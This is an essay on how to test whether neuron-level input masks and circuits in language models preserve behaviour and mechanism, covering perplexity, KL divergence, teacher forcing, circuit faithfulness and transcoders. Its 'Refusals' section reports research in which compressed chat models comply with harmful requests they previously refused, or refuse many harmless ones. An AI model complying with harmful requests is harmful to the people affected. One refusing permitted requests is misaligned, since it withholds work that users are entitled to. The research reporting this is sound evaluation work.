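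The main reason given for training sparse connections is that they don't arise by themselves. In ordinary dictionaries of features, each feature is slightly sensitive to many earlier ones, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

Ranking connections one at a time misses such a joint effect, as it does with masks, and it can also put irrelevant connections first. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest positive connections, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, joined features that were never active together in the roughly 150 million tokens they checked. Such a connection probably never affects the later feature. When they reweighted connections by how often the two features were active together, the lists became easier to interpret, but some extremely weak connections rose to the top.

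The post doesn't measure how much the weak connections contribute in total, so its argument identifies a risk of unknown size. When masks kept about a tenth of the inputs to native neurons, the inputs left out mattered little on average. But a list shorter than the author's threshold of about 20 connections would also leave out thousands of the inputs that those masks kept.

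## What perplexity measures and what tests of behaviour add

Knittel and Pfister judged their all-layer masks by perplexity alone. Perplexity averages over many tokens, so it can stay almost constant while a model's predictions change a lot on a few of them. Research on compressed models includes many examples of this and several other measures that could be applied to masks.

### An average over tokens

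To compute perplexity, researchers run a model on existing text and record the probability p that it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss on a token is −ln p, measured in nats, and

perplexity = exp( average of −ln p over all tokens )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have an average loss of 3.0 nats and a perplexity of 20.

Suppose masking raises this model's loss by 5 nats on 1% of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability of each affected token falls about 148-fold, from 5% to 0.03%, but the average loss rises by only 0.05 nats, and perplexity goes from 20 to about 21. Perplexity would rise by the same amount if masking added 0.05 nats to the loss on every token, which would lower each probability by only about a twentieth. Perplexity therefore can't distinguish a masked model that is almost intact from one that fails badly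 on 1% of tokens, which might be the names or the numbers.

Perplexity also rewards confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues that a confident model that is sometimes wrong can score better than a less confident model that is more accurate. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 gets all ten right and has a perplexity of 1.82. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.2 on two gets only eight right but has a better perplexity, 1.39.

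### Comparing the masked model with the original

Perplexity compares a model with a text. To measure how far a masked model has moved from the original, one has to run both on the same text and compare their predictions at each position. KL divergence does this with the formula

KL = Σ p(v) ln [ p(v) / q(v) ]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and masked models give to token v. Total variation, which Kervadec and colleagues used for their subgraphs, is half the sum of the absolute differences. Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models have the same most likely token. Here are two examples with three possible tokens:

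| | Original | Masked | KL | Total variation | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | No |
| Confident prediction | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.28 | Yes |

Masking changes the top token only in the close call, even though the KL divergence is twelve times as large for the confident prediction. If the original model had generated the text, masking would raise the average loss by the average KL divergence, apart from sampling noise. Perplexity on a text made up entirely of such close calls would therefore rise by 2%, even though the most likely token had changed at every position.

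*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how these quantities relate in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of top tokens that changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means roughly 3% of top tokens have changed.

KL divergence is harder to convert into a share of changed tokens. Doubling a small change doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence, so the share of changed tokens grows with the square root of KL. The share also depends on how the divergence is spread across tokens. The average KL over 100 tokens is 0.01 if every token has a divergence of 0.01, or if one token has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none. In the second case, at most one prediction can change. For the same KL divergence, the share of changed tokens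 varied about fourfold across models and texts.

This matters little for comparing masks on the same model and text, where the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL in only 0.2% of the pairs that Felicio compared. Across different models and texts, that copy had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%, so total variation would be the better choice for comparing masked GPT-2 with masked Qwen. However, none of the altered copies had neuron-specific masks. The ratio near one seems to depend on changes that affect the output much like random noise, and masks that drop related inputs from many neurons might not behave that way.

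### Answers that change in both directions

Some changed tokens matter much more than others. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence on a set of school maths problems and changed nearly the same share of top tokens. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8.

Accuracy can also miss changes in a model's behaviour, because answers that become right can offset answers that become wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that a compressed model can have about the same accuracy as the original even though many of its answers have changed. They proposed reporting the share of changed answers and the KL divergence alongside accuracy.

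Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove how large this effect can be. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, they could both be right on between 20% and 60% of them. At the lower limit, one model is right and the other wrong on the remaining 80%. The paper's measurements are less convincing. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before and after compression to six bits per weight, but both versions were right on only 29.4% of questions. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 27%, so most of the disagreement may reflect guessing.

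Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, selected questions that Qwen3-8B could answer both in its own words and from a list of four options, then removed half of the model's weights with Wanda. On 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili ones, the pruned model still gave the correct option the highest score but no longer produced the answer without the list.

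In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had typically dropped only to third or fourth place. When the model answered each question ten times with some randomness, at least one answer was correct on 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. When it always chose the most likely token, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. A small change in probability can therefore make a large difference to what a user sees.

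Compression can also damage some kinds of knowledge more than others. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested compressed models on financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ranked the models by how much they had lost on classification, but not on questions with numerical answers. The model pruned with Wanda kept much of its classification performance but lost most of its performance on numerical questions.

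*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a similar gap for rare words. LFM2.5-1.2B, compressed until its perplexity was 24.8, could define 60.4% of the rare words. Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost the same perplexity after compression, 25.0, but could define only 29.1%. This comparison is limited because the two models may have differed before compression and may divide text into tokens differently.

### Refusals

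Ordinary text contains few harmful requests, so a model's response to them has almost no effect on its perplexity. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, studied this in eleven chat models by reducing the precision of the values that attention stores for earlier tokens. With four bits per value, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. With three bits, Llama 3.1's perplexity rose to 31.0, but it complied with only 1.7% of the requests it had previously refused.

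Xu and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations, while perplexity reflects all of them. They also found that compression can make a model both refuse more harmless requests and comply with more unsafe ones. At two bits, Yi-9B refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with more than half of the unsafe requests it had refused before.

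Other measures of text quality have the same limitation. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the output's similarity to reference answers improved or fell by less than two percentage points, while the refusal rate dropped by 12 to 68 points.

Masks chosen by variance may be especially prone to this failure. Suppose an upstream neuron has an activation of 10 on harmful requests and 0 elsewhere, and such requests account for one in 10,000 tokens of the text used to measure variance. The neuron's variance is about 0.01. A neuron that constantly fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.04, so it would rank higher if the dot products were equal. A short list could therefore leave out the neuron that detects harmful requests, and perplexity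 would hardly change. Knittel and Pfister tested no chat models, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

### When a model reads its own output

Researchers normally measure perplexity, KL divergence and top-token agreement with teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct preceding text at every position, whatever it predicted earlier. When a model generates text, it reads its own output instead, so one wrong token can cause later errors. If a masked model had the same top token as the original at 99% of positions, and disagreements were independent, the two would produce 100 identical tokens in a row only 37% of the time.

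In one test of this kind, *Progressive Cramming* (2026) compressed texts into short inputs from which a model was supposed to reproduce them. Even 99% accuracy per token under teacher forcing didn't guarantee a correct copy. Once the model had to continue from its own output, early mistakes left nearly all later positions mismatched. Comparing texts position by position exaggerates the difference, though, because one extra word shifts every later word.

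Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, deleted a random half of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 89.0% to 31.1%, because its output often became repetitive. Jha attributes the contrast to teacher forcing, which hides errors that build up during generation. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, deleting a random half of the experts raised perplexity from 12.2 to 33.9, so a perplexity test would have signalled a problem there.

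A model may also reason correctly and then fail to stop. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths problems that it had solved before pruning:

| Weights removed | Finished with a wrong answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

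At 60%, about two fifths of the unfinished attempts already contained the correct answer, but the model kept going, often in loops. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues gave this pruned model the original's reasoning to read, it assigned the end-of-reasoning marker an average probability of about 0.92 at the point where the original had stopped. In a teacher-forced test, the model's ability to stop would therefore have looked almost intact.

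*Looped Latent Attention* (2026) reports the same problem in a method for compressing stored attention values. KL divergence was low on text from the original model, but the compressed model sometimes wrote long maths solutions that never ended. Training the compressed model on its own output brought its accuracy close to the original's, even on long solutions.

Behaviour can change even when most answers stay correct. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning increased the average length of a model's reasoning on school maths problems from 386 tokens to 799, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points.

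### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

An average over prompts can mislead in the same way as an average over tokens. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In one task, which Franco and colleagues also used, GPT-2 Small had to pick which of two names in a sentence belonged to the person receiving something. The name with the higher score counted as its answer. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right one would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

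They therefore measured agreement separately on prompts that the model got right and prompts that it got wrong. One circuit came from ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the model's output distribution. With mean ablation, this circuit agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts it got right and only 9.3% of those it got wrong. ACDC is designed to match the whole output distribution, including on mistakes, but mistakes made up only about 1% of the prompts used to find the circuit.

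Zhang and colleagues tried several repairs, both to the ACDC circuit and to one that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

| Circuit | Agreement on the model's mistakes | Agreement on its correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 9.3% | 98.7% |
| ACDC, mistakes given half the total weight | 37.0% | 91.0% |
| ACDC, found on 500 mistakes and 500 correct answers | 44.2% | 91.4% |
| Built by hand | 14.2% | 99.3% |
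| Built by hand, with 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Giving mistakes more weight would lower the ACDC circuit's overall agreement from about 98% to 90.5%, with mistakes on about 0.9% of prompts. The best repair restored the outputs of selected attention heads at particular token positions. On a new test set of 26,000 prompts, it reproduced 137 more of the model's 225 mistakes but lost agreement on 106 of the prompts that the model got right. Overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, so an overall score would have barely shown the large improvement on mistakes. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes, so the choice of heads mattered.

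When a model makes a mistake, its top two scores are often close, so almost any disturbance could change its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers where the top two scores were equally close. In the name task, the hand-built circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers but only 14.8% of the mistakes. For some circuits on science questions, though, the close scores did explain the gap. One circuit for Llama 3.1 8B agreed on 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of mistakes.

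Many of the recovered mistakes in the name task depended on an incidental detail, which object one person gave to the other. When the added heads received information about a snack instead of the original object, the circuit chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Masks may also drop weak influences like this. A masked model could then avoid some of the original model's mistakes, and its perplexity might even improve.

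### The case for perplexity

Perplexity is still a good first test. It doesn't require a chosen task or labelled answers, and every token in the text counts, so a mask can't pass just by preserving the one behaviour a researcher chose to check. It also responds to gradual damage: if the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same but the loss rises by 0.4 nats.

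Perplexity is also precise when measured on a large text collection. Jha's main programming test, by contrast, had only 164 problems, so comparisons between models were uncertain by roughly three to four percentage points in either direction. Perplexity tests the complete model, which matters because *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* showed that smaller internal errors don't always lead to better predictions.

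A large rise in perplexity is usually a reliable warning, but a small rise is much weaker evidence that nothing important has changed. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that perplexity clearly identified the compressed models that had become unusable but couldn't show how much knowledge the others had lost.

Perplexity comparisons are safest between masks on the same model and the same text, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and sometimes on formatting. In Jha's tests, adding the usual chat formatting raised the unpruned Gemma model's perplexity from 12.2 to 170.8, although the model still solved 92.7% of the programming problems. Knittel and Pfister avoid this problem by comparing masks within each model.

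### Testing an all-layer mask

The following tests would cover these different kinds of failure:

| Test | What it could detect |
|---|---|
| Loss change on each token, in ordinary text and in text unlike MiniPile | Severe damage to a few tokens or to rare kinds of text |
| Total variation and top-token agreement with the original | Changed predictions that cancel out in the average loss |
| Task answers, separated by whether the original was right or wrong | Answers that change in both directions, and mistakes that disappear |
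| Length, repetition and endings of generated text | Errors that build up over tokens |
| Responses to harmful and harmless requests, for chat models | Lost refusals and unnecessary ones |

Each test should include variance lists and random lists of the same length, as the perplexity test did. Tests of generated text should also compare two runs of the original model, because random sampling alone makes texts differ.

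GPT-2 Small would be a convenient place to start, since the name task already provides 884 prompts that the unmasked model gets wrong. Researchers could run the masked model on these and on an equal number of prompts that the unmasked model gets right, where the choice between names was just as close. If the masked model chose the same name as the unmasked model in nearly all cases, including the mistakes, that would be stronger evidence of preserved behaviour on this task than an almost unchanged perplexity.

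## Whether a mask that preserves the output describes the model's own mechanism

A masked model could match the original on every test in the previous section and still reach its predictions by different steps. Its input lists would then be wrong for the original model, though correct for the masked one, and could mislead anyone who used them to predict how the original handles an unusual prompt. Research on circuits includes several such cases and some tests that detect them.

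### Models trained to have few connections

Most circuit research looks for a small part inside an ordinary dense model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so every neuron had few connections.

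They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that kept the task loss at 0.15 with all other units fixed at their averages. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with the same overall loss. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

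The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit closes nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works the same way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of a mechanism than a preserved output, because nobody used the long lists to choose the circuit.

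Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, so Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every block. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, and translated the change back into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These edits suggest that both models represent the type of quotation mark, but the dense model could still compute it from many more inputs than the sparse one.

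### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Gao and colleagues found circuits by adjusting a mask with gradient descent until it gave a low task loss with few units. This produced far smaller circuits than ranking units by estimated importance. The search may be better at finding the units the model relies on, but it may also be better at finding units that happen to give the right answer.

In a later replication, the pruning method found circuits even for a task that the model would not be expected to have learned, a clear sign that the method can succeed by accident. The replication used weight-sparse models trained on simple stories, and it mostly set removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third.

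In the ordinary version of that task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita ran home," and must continue with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of these right, while a circuit of about 10 nodes was enough for a similar loss on the real task. This difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but finding a small circuit that performs a task well does not establish that the model itself performs the task.

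Some units also changed roles. In the original model, one unit had positive activations on male names and was close to zero elsewhere. After pruning, it had negative activations on female names instead. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attended to the name spread its attention evenly over the whole text. The circuit still worked, because the units it kept were active almost only on names.

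A third task showed how much the result could depend on chance. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Out of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random starting masks and the order of the data, 77 reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. The original model gave it an average probability of 0.81, so those circuits can't be the mechanism the model used.

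These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Zero ablation may also have made the results worse. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes, and the replication suggests that mean-ablation circuits might have been more faithful.

### How normalisation can rescue a weak signal

Pruning usually shortens the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Suppose ten units each add 1 to the direction that favours the correct token, and the full model's stream has a length of 100. Dividing by that length gives a component of 10/100 = 0.1 in that direction. If a circuit keeps only one of the ten units, but pruning also cuts the stream's length to 5, the component is 1/5 = 0.2. The circuit then favours the correct token twice as strongly as the full model, even though it has lost 90% of the signal.

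The replication found that the final residual stream had a smaller norm in the pruned models, as this account predicts. It then froze the normalisation factors at the original model's values, which in the example would mean dividing by 100 again and leaving a component of only 0.01. With the factors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

However, freezing did not reliably make circuits more faithful. On sentences where both people had the same gender, it improved performance in the wider of two models but worsened it in the narrower one. Normalisation can explain part of why the circuits were so small, but there must be another reason why the wrong ones passed.

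### Removed parts that cancel

A mask can also succeed because the effects of the removed parts cancel. If one component raises the score of "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it by 5. A search for small circuits will therefore classify both as unimportant.

A search can exploit this freedom further. Suppose 20 units each raise a score by 1 and another 20 each lower it by 1, for a total of 0. Removing 15 of the units that lower the score raises the total to 15, even though the remaining units do nothing new. With thousands of units, a search that optimises the output can probably find such a combination for almost any answer, which may be how the nonsense circuit arose.

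The proposed remedy is to remove many different subsets of the supposedly unimportant parts. If those parts really don't matter, it should make no difference which of them are present. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies this rule to parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. A trained network estimates the importance g of each piece on each token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

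m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while one with an importance of 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. Training tries random values of r and also adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

A 2025 version of the method used only random values, and researchers applied it to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small. The 2026 version decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On an average token, 205 of the about 10,000 pieces in use were important. Randomly ablating the others raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model reached after about 27% of its training.

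The paper then looked for the pieces of the model behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One search required only that the model still make this prediction with all other pieces removed, and it kept 6 pieces. Another search also used random and adversarial ablation and kept 150.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her", all others removed | Others randomly ablated | Others adversarially ablated |
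|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

With the rest of the model removed, both circuits make more confident predictions than the full model, which is a reason for caution. Much of what they leave out normally raises the probability of other words. Random ablation didn't expose the small circuit's weakness, and a search that used only random ablation kept 14 pieces that failed the adversarial test just as badly.

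However, the 6 pieces match the strongest pathways in the larger circuit almost exactly. One pathway carries the fact that a princess is female to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. The small circuit therefore identifies real parts of the computation, but the parts it leaves out also matter.

Fixed ablation can also make a necessary part look unnecessary. On a prompt where the model had to close an angle bracket, removing a group of attention pieces from the full model lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the circuit, with everything outside it already removed, left the probability close to 1. According to the paper, any method that identifies important parts by masking without an adversary is likely to have this problem.

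An adversarial test can also be too strict. The KL divergence of the decomposed model's predictions from the original's was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 optimisation steps, but 40.2 after 320. Part of that damage may come from small interference effects that would almost never combine this way in practice. The paper does not settle how much robustness an explanation needs, but in this evaluation it restricts the adversary to one set of choices for a whole batch of text, so the adversary can't tune the interference to each token.

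### Trained substitutes that compute something else

The transcoders in the rebuilt models raise a related problem, because their training rewards accurate and sparse outputs but doesn't reward reproducing the original model's steps. Olah (2025) demonstrates this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a model that returns the absolute value of each entry in its input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the natural solution, which has two features per entry, one for positive values and one for negative.

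Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature just for this input. Using one feature instead of three reduces the penalty on active features, so training favours memorising the input, although the original model processes it like any other.

A small change to the input reveals the difference. Suppose the memorised feature outputs (s, s, s), where s is the sum of the first three entries minus 2, or zero if that is negative. Its output is correct on (1, 1, 1). If the first entry falls to 0.5, the original model gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) because all three of its outputs depend on the same sum.

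Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match both the original's output and its Jacobian, the table of its slopes. This removed the memorised feature from the toy model but left some other features slightly distorted. An exact match may not be desirable in a real model, where superposition adds many small slopes that an explanation should probably ignore.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the model performs. In another toy experiment, researchers built a two-layer network that computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every activation on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, although the network itself can't produce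 its answer without the second-layer neuron.

The researchers attribute the skipped steps to the sparsity penalty. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature there adds more. In GPT-2 Small, their cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, and ordinary transcoders showed no such imbalance. This is consistent with the explanation, but it is only indirect evidence that the transcoder skipped steps in GPT-2, because nobody knows the model's true circuits.

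### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A network can have more than one smallest circuit that preserves its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting just one node to zero never changes the output, so A and B are each enough on their own. They are also equally small, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't determine which one to choose.

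Intervening on single nodes helps tell possible circuits apart. If the input is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1. A circuit containing both nodes also outputs 1, but a circuit containing only A outputs 0 and so fails the test. Without such interventions, the final output isn't enough to distinguish between these circuits, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

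Larger models seem to have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of it, where two circuits reproduce a behaviour almost equally well but share few connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the effect of individual connections in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the recipient. The effects varied strongly between prompts, and small changes to the data or settings led to very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also warns that replacing examples with equivalent ones can change the result substantially.

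Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using rare tokens in some runs and common ones in others. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also worked for the others. A core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own varying circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Each set of circuits therefore has to be checked to see whether its instability matters.

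A circuit with a higher faithfulness score isn't necessarily better either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same search method, and the higher-scoring circuit sometimes behaved worse on new prompts.

### Which objections apply to the neuron-specific masks

Knittel and Pfister choose their masks with a relevance score that uses only weights and activation variances. This rules out the most obvious way for a mask to succeed by accident, which is a search that removes inputs because doing so improves the output. They tested the masks on new text that required predictions of every kind rather than a choice between two words, so a mask that worked by luck on a nonsense task would have little chance here. The masks also keep the model's own neurons and weights, so they can't add new features that memorise inputs, as Olah's transcoder did.

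A list is also unlikely to omit a large cancelling pair, since both members would score highly. Cancellation among thousands of small inputs is harder to rule out. Suppose a mask removes 38,700 inputs to a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, and each removal typically adds an error of 0.01 with a random sign. The total error would be about 2. An adversary that could choose which inputs to remove on each token might remove only those with positive errors, raising the total to about 150. Hardly any mask could pass such a test, so failing it would mean little.

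Restoring random subsets of the dropped inputs would be more informative. If the errors in this example are independent, restoring a random half of the dropped inputs lowers the typical error from 2 to about 1.4. But if two groups of inputs usually cancel, restoring one group makes the error larger. In the all-layer test, researchers could restore the dropped inputs gradually, in several random orders, and measure perplexity at each step. If perplexity rose at any step, that would suggest the mask had relied on cancellation. A harder test would let an adversary choose which inputs to restore, but require the same choice for a large batch of text.

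Neurons could change roles even when the masks preserve the model's output. The strong correlations in the single-neuron test suggest that they mostly don't when masked one at a time, but perplexity can't show whether this holds when every layer is masked. The existing masks could be used to check this by correlating each neuron's activation in the fully masked model with its original activation. This would show whether the neurons still respond to the same text or whether the model predicts well for some other reason.

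Normalisation is a smaller concern. It can't inflate a weak signal in the single-neuron test, because Z comes from the unaltered run, but it might in the all-layer test. Running the all-layer test with the original Z and again with a recomputed Z would measure the size of this effect. Rescaling would help both targeted and random lists, though perhaps not equally, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them alone.

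Redundant inputs cause less trouble for these masks than for a search for the smallest circuit. If A and B always carry the same signal with the same strength, they get the same score, so a list will normally include both or neither. The lists should also be fairly stable, because the method has no random starting point and averages over a large amount of text. But other lists may work too. Ranking inputs by dot product alone worked almost as well in three GPT-2 models. Knittel and Pfister don't report how many inputs the two kinds of list share, and they don't compare lists built from different text collections.

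Gao and colleagues consider mean ablation an imperfect test and recommend a variant of causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with its value on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a neuron depends only on the inputs in its list, the dropped inputs should be interchangeable with those from any other text. Replacing them all with their values at one random token would give an error about 41% larger than using averages, because the replacement varies as much as the original. It would also keep the neuron's activation varying by roughly the normal amount, which averages don't.

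The remaining question is whether the parts a mask keeps are necessary. *MechRL* (2026) checks whether a circuit contains components that people had already identified, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. Knittel and Pfister's random lists cover only the last of these checks. For a single neuron, necessity is partly true by definition, because high-scoring inputs are the ones with larger effects, though any one of several thousand inputs may still matter very little.

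For the whole model, comparing targeted and random lists at a 75% share gives only indirect evidence. It implies that some connections above the lowest-ranked quarter matter, but these could be anywhere in the top 75%, not just in the top tenth.

A direct test would reverse the masks, replacing the top 10% of each neuron's inputs with averages and keeping the other 90%. The comparison would be a run that replaces the same number of randomly chosen inputs for each neuron. If perplexity rose far more with the reversed masks than in the random run, the top inputs would be necessary as a group. If it rose only slightly more, the model could largely do without them, and a list that passed the all-layer test would be one of several sets of inputs that can support the same predictions.
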